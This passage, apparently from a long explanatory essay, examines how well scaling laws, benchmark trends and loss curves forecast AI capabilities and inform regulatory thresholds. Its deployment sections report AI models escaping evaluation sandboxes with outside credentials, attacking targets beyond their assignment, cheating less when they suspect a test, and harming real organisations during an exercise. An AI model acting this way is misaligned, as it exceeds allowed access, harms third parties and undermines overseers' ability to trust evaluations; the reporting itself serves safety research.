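A researcher can also forecast scores without training any models. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this with about a hundred public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024).

Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to models' scores on standard benchmarks. This method finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models, and they treated each combination as a measure of general capability. Within a family of models, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though some families get more capability from the same compute than others. They then fitted an S-curve that predicts performance on a harder task, such as acting as an agent, from capability, and assumed that the same curve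 holds for all families.

Several abilities that had looked emergent followed smooth curves on this scale. The fits also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. Using models from many families provides more points along the S-curve than one developer could afford to get by training its own models.

But predicting a finished model's hard score from its easy scores is different from predicting the score of a model that does not exist yet. Forecasters must first predict the unbuilt model's capability from a line for its family, and that family's data or methods may change. The public models also differ in many ways at once, so the fit cannot separate the effect of scale from that of the training recipe. Ohm could isolate the effect of temperature because he varied it and left the wires alone.

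### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On some tasks, larger models once scored worse than smaller ones. Researchers call this inverse scaling, and in 2022 a group of them offered prizes for examples. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the eleven tasks that resulted.

*Agentic Large Language Models* explains one of them, Hindsight Neglect, in which the model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone had a 10% chance of winning $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, and happened to win. The correct answer is no, because the expected result was a loss of $85. But the model first sees several worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Larger models were more likely to wrongly infer from these examples that a bet was good if it won.

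Extending this trend would have given the wrong forecast. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reran the eleven tasks with PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. Performance kept falling with model size on only four tasks, and on six it fell and then rose. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, and most of the newer reasoning models tested in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) had near-perfect accuracy on that task.

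The PaLM models give clearer evidence about scale because they shared a design, whereas GPT-4 and the reasoning models also had different later training. Some declines may not reverse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* introduced new tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer, although longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference on the older prize tasks.

### A forecast of abilities without names

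OpenAI's published losses run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes the skills that appeared as the loss fell, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then results on open mathematics problems. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts the loss of the first model with groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76.

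Pachocki extrapolated from this record in November 2026 while arguing for shared limits on training. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says that developers may not be testing for them yet. This range applies only to OpenAI's loss scale, because Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

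Unlike Krajewski's and Meta's forecasts, this one gives a range of loss but no task, score or margin of error. It rests on a few past cases, which are also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the company's progress in that period came from other parts of training.

A small fall in loss might matter a great deal. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 makes a 100-token passage about 1,100 times as probable on average, since e⁷ is about 1,100. As in the ten-token example, small gains per token could turn a long task from nearly impossible into routine. But many different programs can solve the same problem, so the probability of one exact text is a poor guide to success. The calculation also does not identify which tasks would change.

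A physicist in 1910 could have made a similar forecast, that cooling metals further would reveal something new. The discovery of superconductivity a year later would have proved the forecast right. Nobody could have used it to design a superconducting magnet, but it would have been a good reason to measure more properties at low temperatures. Pachocki's forecast similarly gives developers a reason to test new models for a wide range of abilities, including ones that no current benchmark covers.

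The forecast is also very hard to prove wrong, because people will probably find some important new use for almost any stronger model. Pachocki could make it testable by listing tasks that no current model can do and predicting how many a model with a loss of 0.69 will solve. To check that the lower loss made the difference, OpenAI would also need to give a model with a loss of 0.76 the same later training and the same inference compute.

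## Do the predictions carry over to deployment, including to dangerous behaviour?

Developers can test a new model for many abilities before release, but no test fully matches the conditions of use. In deployment, people write prompts unlike any test question. They connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, and give it tasks that take hundreds of steps. They also send far more queries than any test contains, and some keep rewording a request until the model does something it should refuse.

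Results on short tasks can be misleading about longer ones, even if the tasks differ only in length, because errors compound over the steps of a task as they do over the tokens of an answer. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and can't be repaired, it will finish about 90% of 10-step tasks but under 1% of 500-step tasks. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly with length, but developers still have to measure how much more slowly.

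### When the inputs change

Much of the early evidence on changed inputs comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared models' accuracy on images like their training images with their accuracy on images from elsewhere, including satellite photographs and pictures of wildlife. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually fell close to a line, so a model's accuracy on familiar images could be used to predict how much accuracy it would lose on unfamiliar ones. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on familiar images and 55%, 67.5% and 80% on unfamiliar ones (invented numbers). A fourth model that scores 94% on familiar images should then score about 85% on unfamiliar ones.

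Models with different designs, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training fell on the same line. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of the images and for a set of tissue images. Miller and colleagues offer a theory in which the fit depends on how the new inputs change the way features vary together. A developer would already need to know something about the new inputs to use the theory.

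For language models, researchers relate one loss to another. Suppose that, for the same series of models, the loss on web text is E₁ + k₁/C^p and the loss on computer code is E₂ + k₂/C^q, where C is training compute. Eliminating C gives

L₂ − E₂ = K(L₁ − E₁)^(q/p)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two losses and K is a constant. If q/p is 1.33, halving the web loss above its floor cuts the code loss above its floor to 40%. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found that relations of this form hold between many pairs of datasets, and that they extrapolated well to 20 times the largest compute in the fit. They can also save compute. A developer who has already fitted a scaling law to one dataset may need only a few runs on a second. With eight runs on ProofPile 2, a collection of mathematical and scientific text, the loss-to-loss method could predict better than a separate scaling law fitted to those eight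 runs.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that the pretraining data determines these curves. The curves changed little when they varied the model size, training settings or tokenizer, or when they replaced a Transformer such as Llama with Mamba, which has a quite different design. This fits the earlier comparison of models trained on C4 and RedPajama, in which the training text affected which models did better at equal loss.

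A developer can therefore expect a larger model trained on the same text to stay on the old curve, but needs a new curve if the text changes. In either case, the developer also needs a sample of the new inputs to measure the loss on. This can be collected from current users, but not for uses that people invent after the model's release.

### From more code to more software

A model that does as well on real inputs as on a benchmark may still be less useful than its score suggests, because finishing the work involves other people and steps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared the output of developers who adopted AI tools with that of similar developers over time. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. The cumulative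 gain was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

The gains shrank at later stages of production. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% rise in coding activity came with 50% more projects and 30% more releases. That means developers made more than twice as many commits per release as before. Some of those releases may have been larger or better, which a count of releases doesn't measure. But in four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but none in total usage.

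They explain the pattern by weak links. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and get it ready for users, and more code does little to replace that effort. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25 for AI and human effort. A standard formula with this elasticity is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

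where Y is output, A is the AI's contribution, H is human effort, and the equal weights are invented. All three start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. If A rises to 100, output rises by 26%. Almost all the gain has come by the first step, and a benchmark that measured only A would keep rising.

A curve of coding scores is therefore a poor guide to how much more software people will release or use. The estimate of 0.25 describes how people worked with the tools up to early 2026, and the relation between scores and output could change. If AI agents take over reviewing and testing, they will relieve the bottleneck, and output could rise faster than the estimate implies.

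### Forecasting answers that no test has produced

Averages matter less for dangerous behaviour, since a single set of working instructions for a chemical weapon could do great harm. Tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A harmful answer that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly not show up in the test but will occur often in use.

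*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting rare harmful answers. The method starts with a query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model will give the harmful answer to that query. A model can refuse a query a hundred times and still have a small chance of answering it. For a fixed harmful sentence, the researchers can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without sampling answers until the sentence appears.

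Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p, so they forecast how high p will be for the worst query among n:

1. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, at high scores. The slope a is negative.
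3. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.
4. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Converting this score back into a probability gives −ln pₙ = k/n^c, where c = −1/a and k = e^(b/a).

The result is a power law with the same form as the one Krajewski and colleagues used for benchmark scores, but with the number of queries instead of compute.

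In an invented example, a test has 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by two thirds. This gives a c of 0.176 and a k of about 31.

| Queries | −ln p | Chance that the worst query succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
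| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

If the model answers each query once, adding up the chances for all the queries gives the risk of at least one harmful answer. That risk is about 1 in 6,000 in the 1,000-query test, so the developer would almost certainly see no harmful answers. With a million queries, the risk is about 70%.

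Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They generated 100,000 queries for each subject and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average the forecast was off by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50. A simpler method, which assumed all the scores followed a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

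The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error was calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these misses may be harmless, since mistaking one in a trillion for one in a quadrillion makes little practical difference.

In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any answer containing a key piece of the dangerous information, and estimated p by sampling 100 or 500 answers to each query. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

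They also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave a model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a business writes for its assistant. The average error was 5 percentage points. When no test prompt had led the model to prefer the misaligned option, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it is free to act.

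All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Engineers make a similar assumption when they use extreme-value theory to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. That assumption fails if a city paves the land upstream, because the old records no longer reflect how the river behaves.

Users can break this assumption deliberately. In the example, the worst of a million queries works one time in 15. If the person who finds it posts it online and 100 others try it once each, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The formula treats each query as a fresh draw, so it does not account for people copying a query because it works. Jones and colleagues list adaptive adversaries and new uses as limitations of their study. They suggest repeating the forecast on real queries during deployment, which would at least capture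 gradual changes in how people use the model.

Their experiments also extrapolate over at most three powers of ten in the number of queries. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating over six powers of ten.

### Conduct does not follow one curve

Jones and colleagues' method forecasts how one finished model will behave over more queries. Forecasting how the next model will behave would require a stable relation between scale and behaviour, and recent models give little reason to expect one.

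Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that the model is more skilled and escapes less often.

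Mythos 5.2 was also better than Opus 5.5 at finding software flaws, rediscovering 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Even so, the two models left the sandbox about equally often.

OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity exercises in which a model could attack targets outside its assignment. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempts rather than what users of the public version would see.

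Misbehaviour did not increase in newer Claude models or decrease in GPT-6 Astra. Developers can change what they reward and penalise from one model to the next, and scaling laws have no term for that choice. Exposure to sabotage doesn't simply follow scale either. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the effect of poisoned training data depended on the number of bad documents, not on their share of the training text.

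### Models that suspect a test

The sandbox rates come from tests, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes AISI's examination of this before the release of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

A low overall rate of violations is compatible with a high rate in the runs where the model doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and breaks a rule in 3.1% of all runs. (The two figures come from different tests of Mythos 5.2, so this is only an illustration.) The rate in the other 4% of runs would be 3.1% if suspicion made no difference, but 78% if all the violations happened in those runs. An evaluator who wants to know how the model acts when it suspects nothing has to examine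 those runs separately, and 1,000 runs would contain only about 40 of them.

A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing that it is one, and even that belief may not change what the model does. The test results would carry over to deployment if the model were just as suspicious of its real users, or if suspicion didn't affect its actions. Evaluators therefore have to find out whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

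In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one artificial task, but it suggests that a correction for test awareness measured on one version could be badly wrong for the next.

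In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in the tests. Test results therefore can't be assumed to give a lower limit on misbehaviour in real use, as they would if all models behaved better when they suspected a test.

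Hsu and Arnesen think a model's beliefs about the purpose of the test explain the gap. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would heed in ordinary work. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. In an experiment, telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. A test result can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the model and how it interprets the task.

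A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with real internet access and with its cyber safeguards disabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

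The most direct check is to measure how models behave in deployment, as a developer checks a loss forecast against a held-out run. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found. In an assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, which could still mean up to 100 per million. This count includes only the actions that the monitors catch. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

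## Can trends by release date be extrapolated, and can safety limits rest on them?

Many public forecasts of AI fit a line to model performance by release date and extend it, rather than using a scaling law. Release dates are easy to look up, whereas developers rarely publish how much compute a model took. A trend by date can also be used to predict when something will happen, which is what most people want to know. Proposals to limit AI development often rely on such trends because a limit agreed today has to suit models that do not exist yet.

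### What changes along with the date

A scaling law varies compute while holding the training method fixed, but in a trend by release date, spending, data and methods all change together. Suppose that the loss above the floor is k/(mC)^p, where C is compute and m is the factor by which better methods multiply its effect. With the published Chinchilla exponents and the best split of compute between parameters and text, p is about 0.15. If compute grows fourfold a year and m triples (an invented figure), the loss above the floor falls by 32% a year. If compute then stops growing but m keeps tripling, the loss above the floor falls by only 16% a year. Extending the earlier trend would therefore overestimate progress, even though the scaling law had not changed.

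A trend by release date can therefore break while every scaling law holds, or continue after a scaling law has failed if new methods make up the difference. When OpenAI published its losses by date, Raschka asked to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

### OpenAI's thirteen base models

OpenAI's chart covers 13 base models, which have only been pretrained, and one unreleased model. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026) lists the values. Models listed in the same row have the same value.

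| Date | Model | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
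| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | unreleased model | 0.732 |

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight line segments to the losses of the 13 base models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026, where the segments meet, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

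The earlier figure of 0.022 averages over two different periods. The loss fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.020 in the two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The pace since February 2026 is about twice that of the first period and 19 times that of the second, so the size of the acceleration depends heavily on which period is used as the baseline.

The first segment forecast later losses poorly. Extending it from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 would have given a loss of about 0.868 for November 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. The error of 0.107 is larger than the whole fall in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2.

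The second segment is a weak basis for the next forecast. It covers only five models, and a single step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, accounts for 0.045 of the total fall of 0.110. Extended from GPT-6.2 Astra, the line reaches a loss of 0.70 around April 2027. That is the upper end of the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities. At the earlier pace, the loss would reach 0.70 in the second half of 2029. The straight line reaches zero in late 2031, which would mean perfect prediction of OpenAI's code. Like Ohm's formula of 1825, it has to fail before it gives an impossible value, and the data points do not show where.

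### Why the loss began to fall faster

According to 日本時事新聞, Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration in a footnote to long-running research and investment in compute, and only part to automation. AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The same article cites a November 2026 OpenAI report in which staff who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered important. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and some said Codex had supplied an important insight.

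Extrapolation depends on which explanation is right. If several years of work happened to produce results at about the same time, the loss may fall more slowly once developers have used up those gains. If AI is speeding up the research, each better model could help produce the next one sooner, and the loss might fall even faster. The largest step of 2026 came with GPT-6 Astra, before Codex had supplied any of the main ideas, so the acceleration up to that point looks mostly like delayed results from earlier work. But AI may also have helped by writing code and running experiments, which a count of ideas leaves out.

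The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. OpenAI may also have failed to correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer fits 5% more code into each token (an invented figure), GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 per old token, and much of the plateau after GPT-4 would disappear. The break in 2026 would look smaller, because the decline before it would be steeper, but the recent fall would remain unless the tokenizer had changed again.

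Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov tested this on open-weight models by measuring their losses on code, web text and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected his estimates of progress. This weakens the objection, although we can't tell from other companies' models how much code OpenAI added to its training text.

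### Anthropic's curve

Twelve days after OpenAI, Anthropic published its own losses, measured on different text. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The values that 机器之心 gives show that the estimated rate of improvement depends heavily on which models one includes. The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Between the last two, it fell by about 0.025 a year. From Mythos Preview to an unreleased model of November 2026, with a loss of 0.225, it fell by 0.043 a year, a clear acceleration. From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, a September release with a loss of 0.243, it fell by only 0.017 a year. Opus 5.5 belongs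 to a smaller line of models than Anthropic's largest, so that comparison understates the company's progress. But outsiders who had only the released models would still have had to make a similar choice about which models to compare.

### Breaks that do not coincide

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) broke from its trend much earlier than OpenAI's pretraining loss did, so loss and ability did not move together. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length before answering, and by 14 points a year among the reasoning models that began to appear in September 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed during the first year of that faster rise. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break.

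METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example in a long chain of thought. As an invented example, suppose that better use of tokens added 10 points to an index in 2025 and better pretraining added 4, and that in 2026 better use of tokens added 4 and better pretraining added 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, even though the pretraining loss had begun to fall much faster. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. If it is right, the straight line in the ECI is the sum of two uneven trends, and it could bend if one slows down without the other speeding up.

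Even the shape of the ECI trend is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date, to each of four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the later data, then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the test. On three measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted results six months ahead. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. On the fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. A six-month test also does little to distinguish curves that may diverge only after several years.

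Anthropic's own acceleration is open to similar doubts. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew the report's chart of Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and showed that a jump in scores at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the points well. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL explains why OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. If so, a forecaster should not expect another doubling merely because AI now helps with research.

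### Time horizons

METR's best-known trend by release date measures capability as a length of time instead of an index score. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This figure describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can keep working.

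Horizons are shorter when the required success rate is higher. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* shows that the trend at 80% success is lower but still exponential. If we assume for illustration that the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or about 1 hour and 12 minutes for Opus 4.5.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or a factor of more than 10 a year. Epoch AI had found a smaller acceleration of 40% in the same measure from October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of 28 with a doubling time of five months and by a factor of 116 with one of 3.5 months.

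Forecasts made from this trend are hard to check because estimates of the horizon are uncertain. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 would have given about 17 hours with a doubling time of seven months, or about 63 hours with one of 3.5 months. METR then estimated the horizon of a model released soon afterwards at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might have been far short of 24 hours or already past it. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of more than 12, or about a year of progress even at the faster pace.

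Such wide intervals arise when a model solves most of the longest tasks. The 50% point then lies near or beyond the end of the task set, so METR has to extrapolate that model's curve before anyone can extrapolate the trend across models. To add longer tasks, METR would have to time people on work that takes days or weeks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

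Even a precise horizon on benchmark tasks could mislead readers about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the fast pace. But Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, so it would not reach the extrapolated values after a fixed delay. Some of the gap may come from converting ECI scores into hours, since METR had not measured these horizons directly.

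A study listed in *Notes*, METR's list of research updates, examined code changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

### A threshold in compute

Despite these problems, lawmakers and developers have to base rules for future models on some quantity. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it as posing systemic risk. The largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was above the threshold in 2024.

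A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so the rule can apply early and needs no benchmark. But it relies on an extrapolation across years and companies, because it assumes that a given amount of compute will continue to produce models of roughly the same ability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year (the invented figure used above), a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 could match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. The threshold would not cover the newer model, but it would still cover a less efficient one that was no more capable.

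Recent disclosures suggest that this is a practical problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less compute than that to train, including models that advanced the frontier, and many had taken far less. Kaplan thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cover more of today's models but would also go out of date as methods improved.

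### A limit on loss

Pachocki wants to tie safety commitments to pretraining loss because it already reflects improvements in methods as well as compute. The proposal, which Davidmanheim quotes in full, has two stages. First, by the time developers begin using models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, they should have agreed on how to evaluate such models, how to challenge the arguments for their safety and what to disclose. Second, they should adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. 日本時事新聞 points out that Pachocki does not give a number for the limit, set a penalty for crossing it or say who would verify the measurements.

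This proposal relies on two extrapolations, one from loss to abilities, including abilities that nobody can yet name, and one from loss to the difficulty of monitoring. OpenAI reported in November that as loss falls, models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. This second relation is arguably the better reason for a limit on loss, since it concerns the problem the milestone is meant to fix. However, OpenAI calls the underlying measure of monitorability imperfect, and the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is below the loss of any model in the table.

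A limit on loss would also leave developers free to improve everything else. Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models gained 6.9 points a year on the ECI at a fixed loss, while the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year without that restriction. At those rates, a rise of 20 points would take 2.9 years at a fixed loss instead of 1.5. If the same ratio held at the frontier, capping the loss would roughly halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result transfers, particularly because developers under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training. That would change the conditions in which he measured the trend, and progress at a fixed loss could become faster than 6.9 points a year.

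Comparing models from different companies is also difficult because their tokenizers differ. In an invented example, one company's tokenizer cuts 1,000 characters of code into 250 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.76 per token. Another company's tokenizer cuts the same code into 400 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.50. The first model predicts the code better, with a total loss of 190 against 200, even though its loss per token is about 50% higher. Dividing each total by the number of characters makes the two models comparable, and Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff quickly called such an adjustment easy.

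Agreeing on the test text is harder. Each company measures loss on its own private data, and the ranking of models trained on different text can depend on the test text. A shared test set would have to stay out of every company's training data. Ivanov's method of using text written after the models were trained is one solution, but regulators would have to renew the text regularly and check that new samples were as hard to predict as the old ones.

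### Kaplan's objections and alternative

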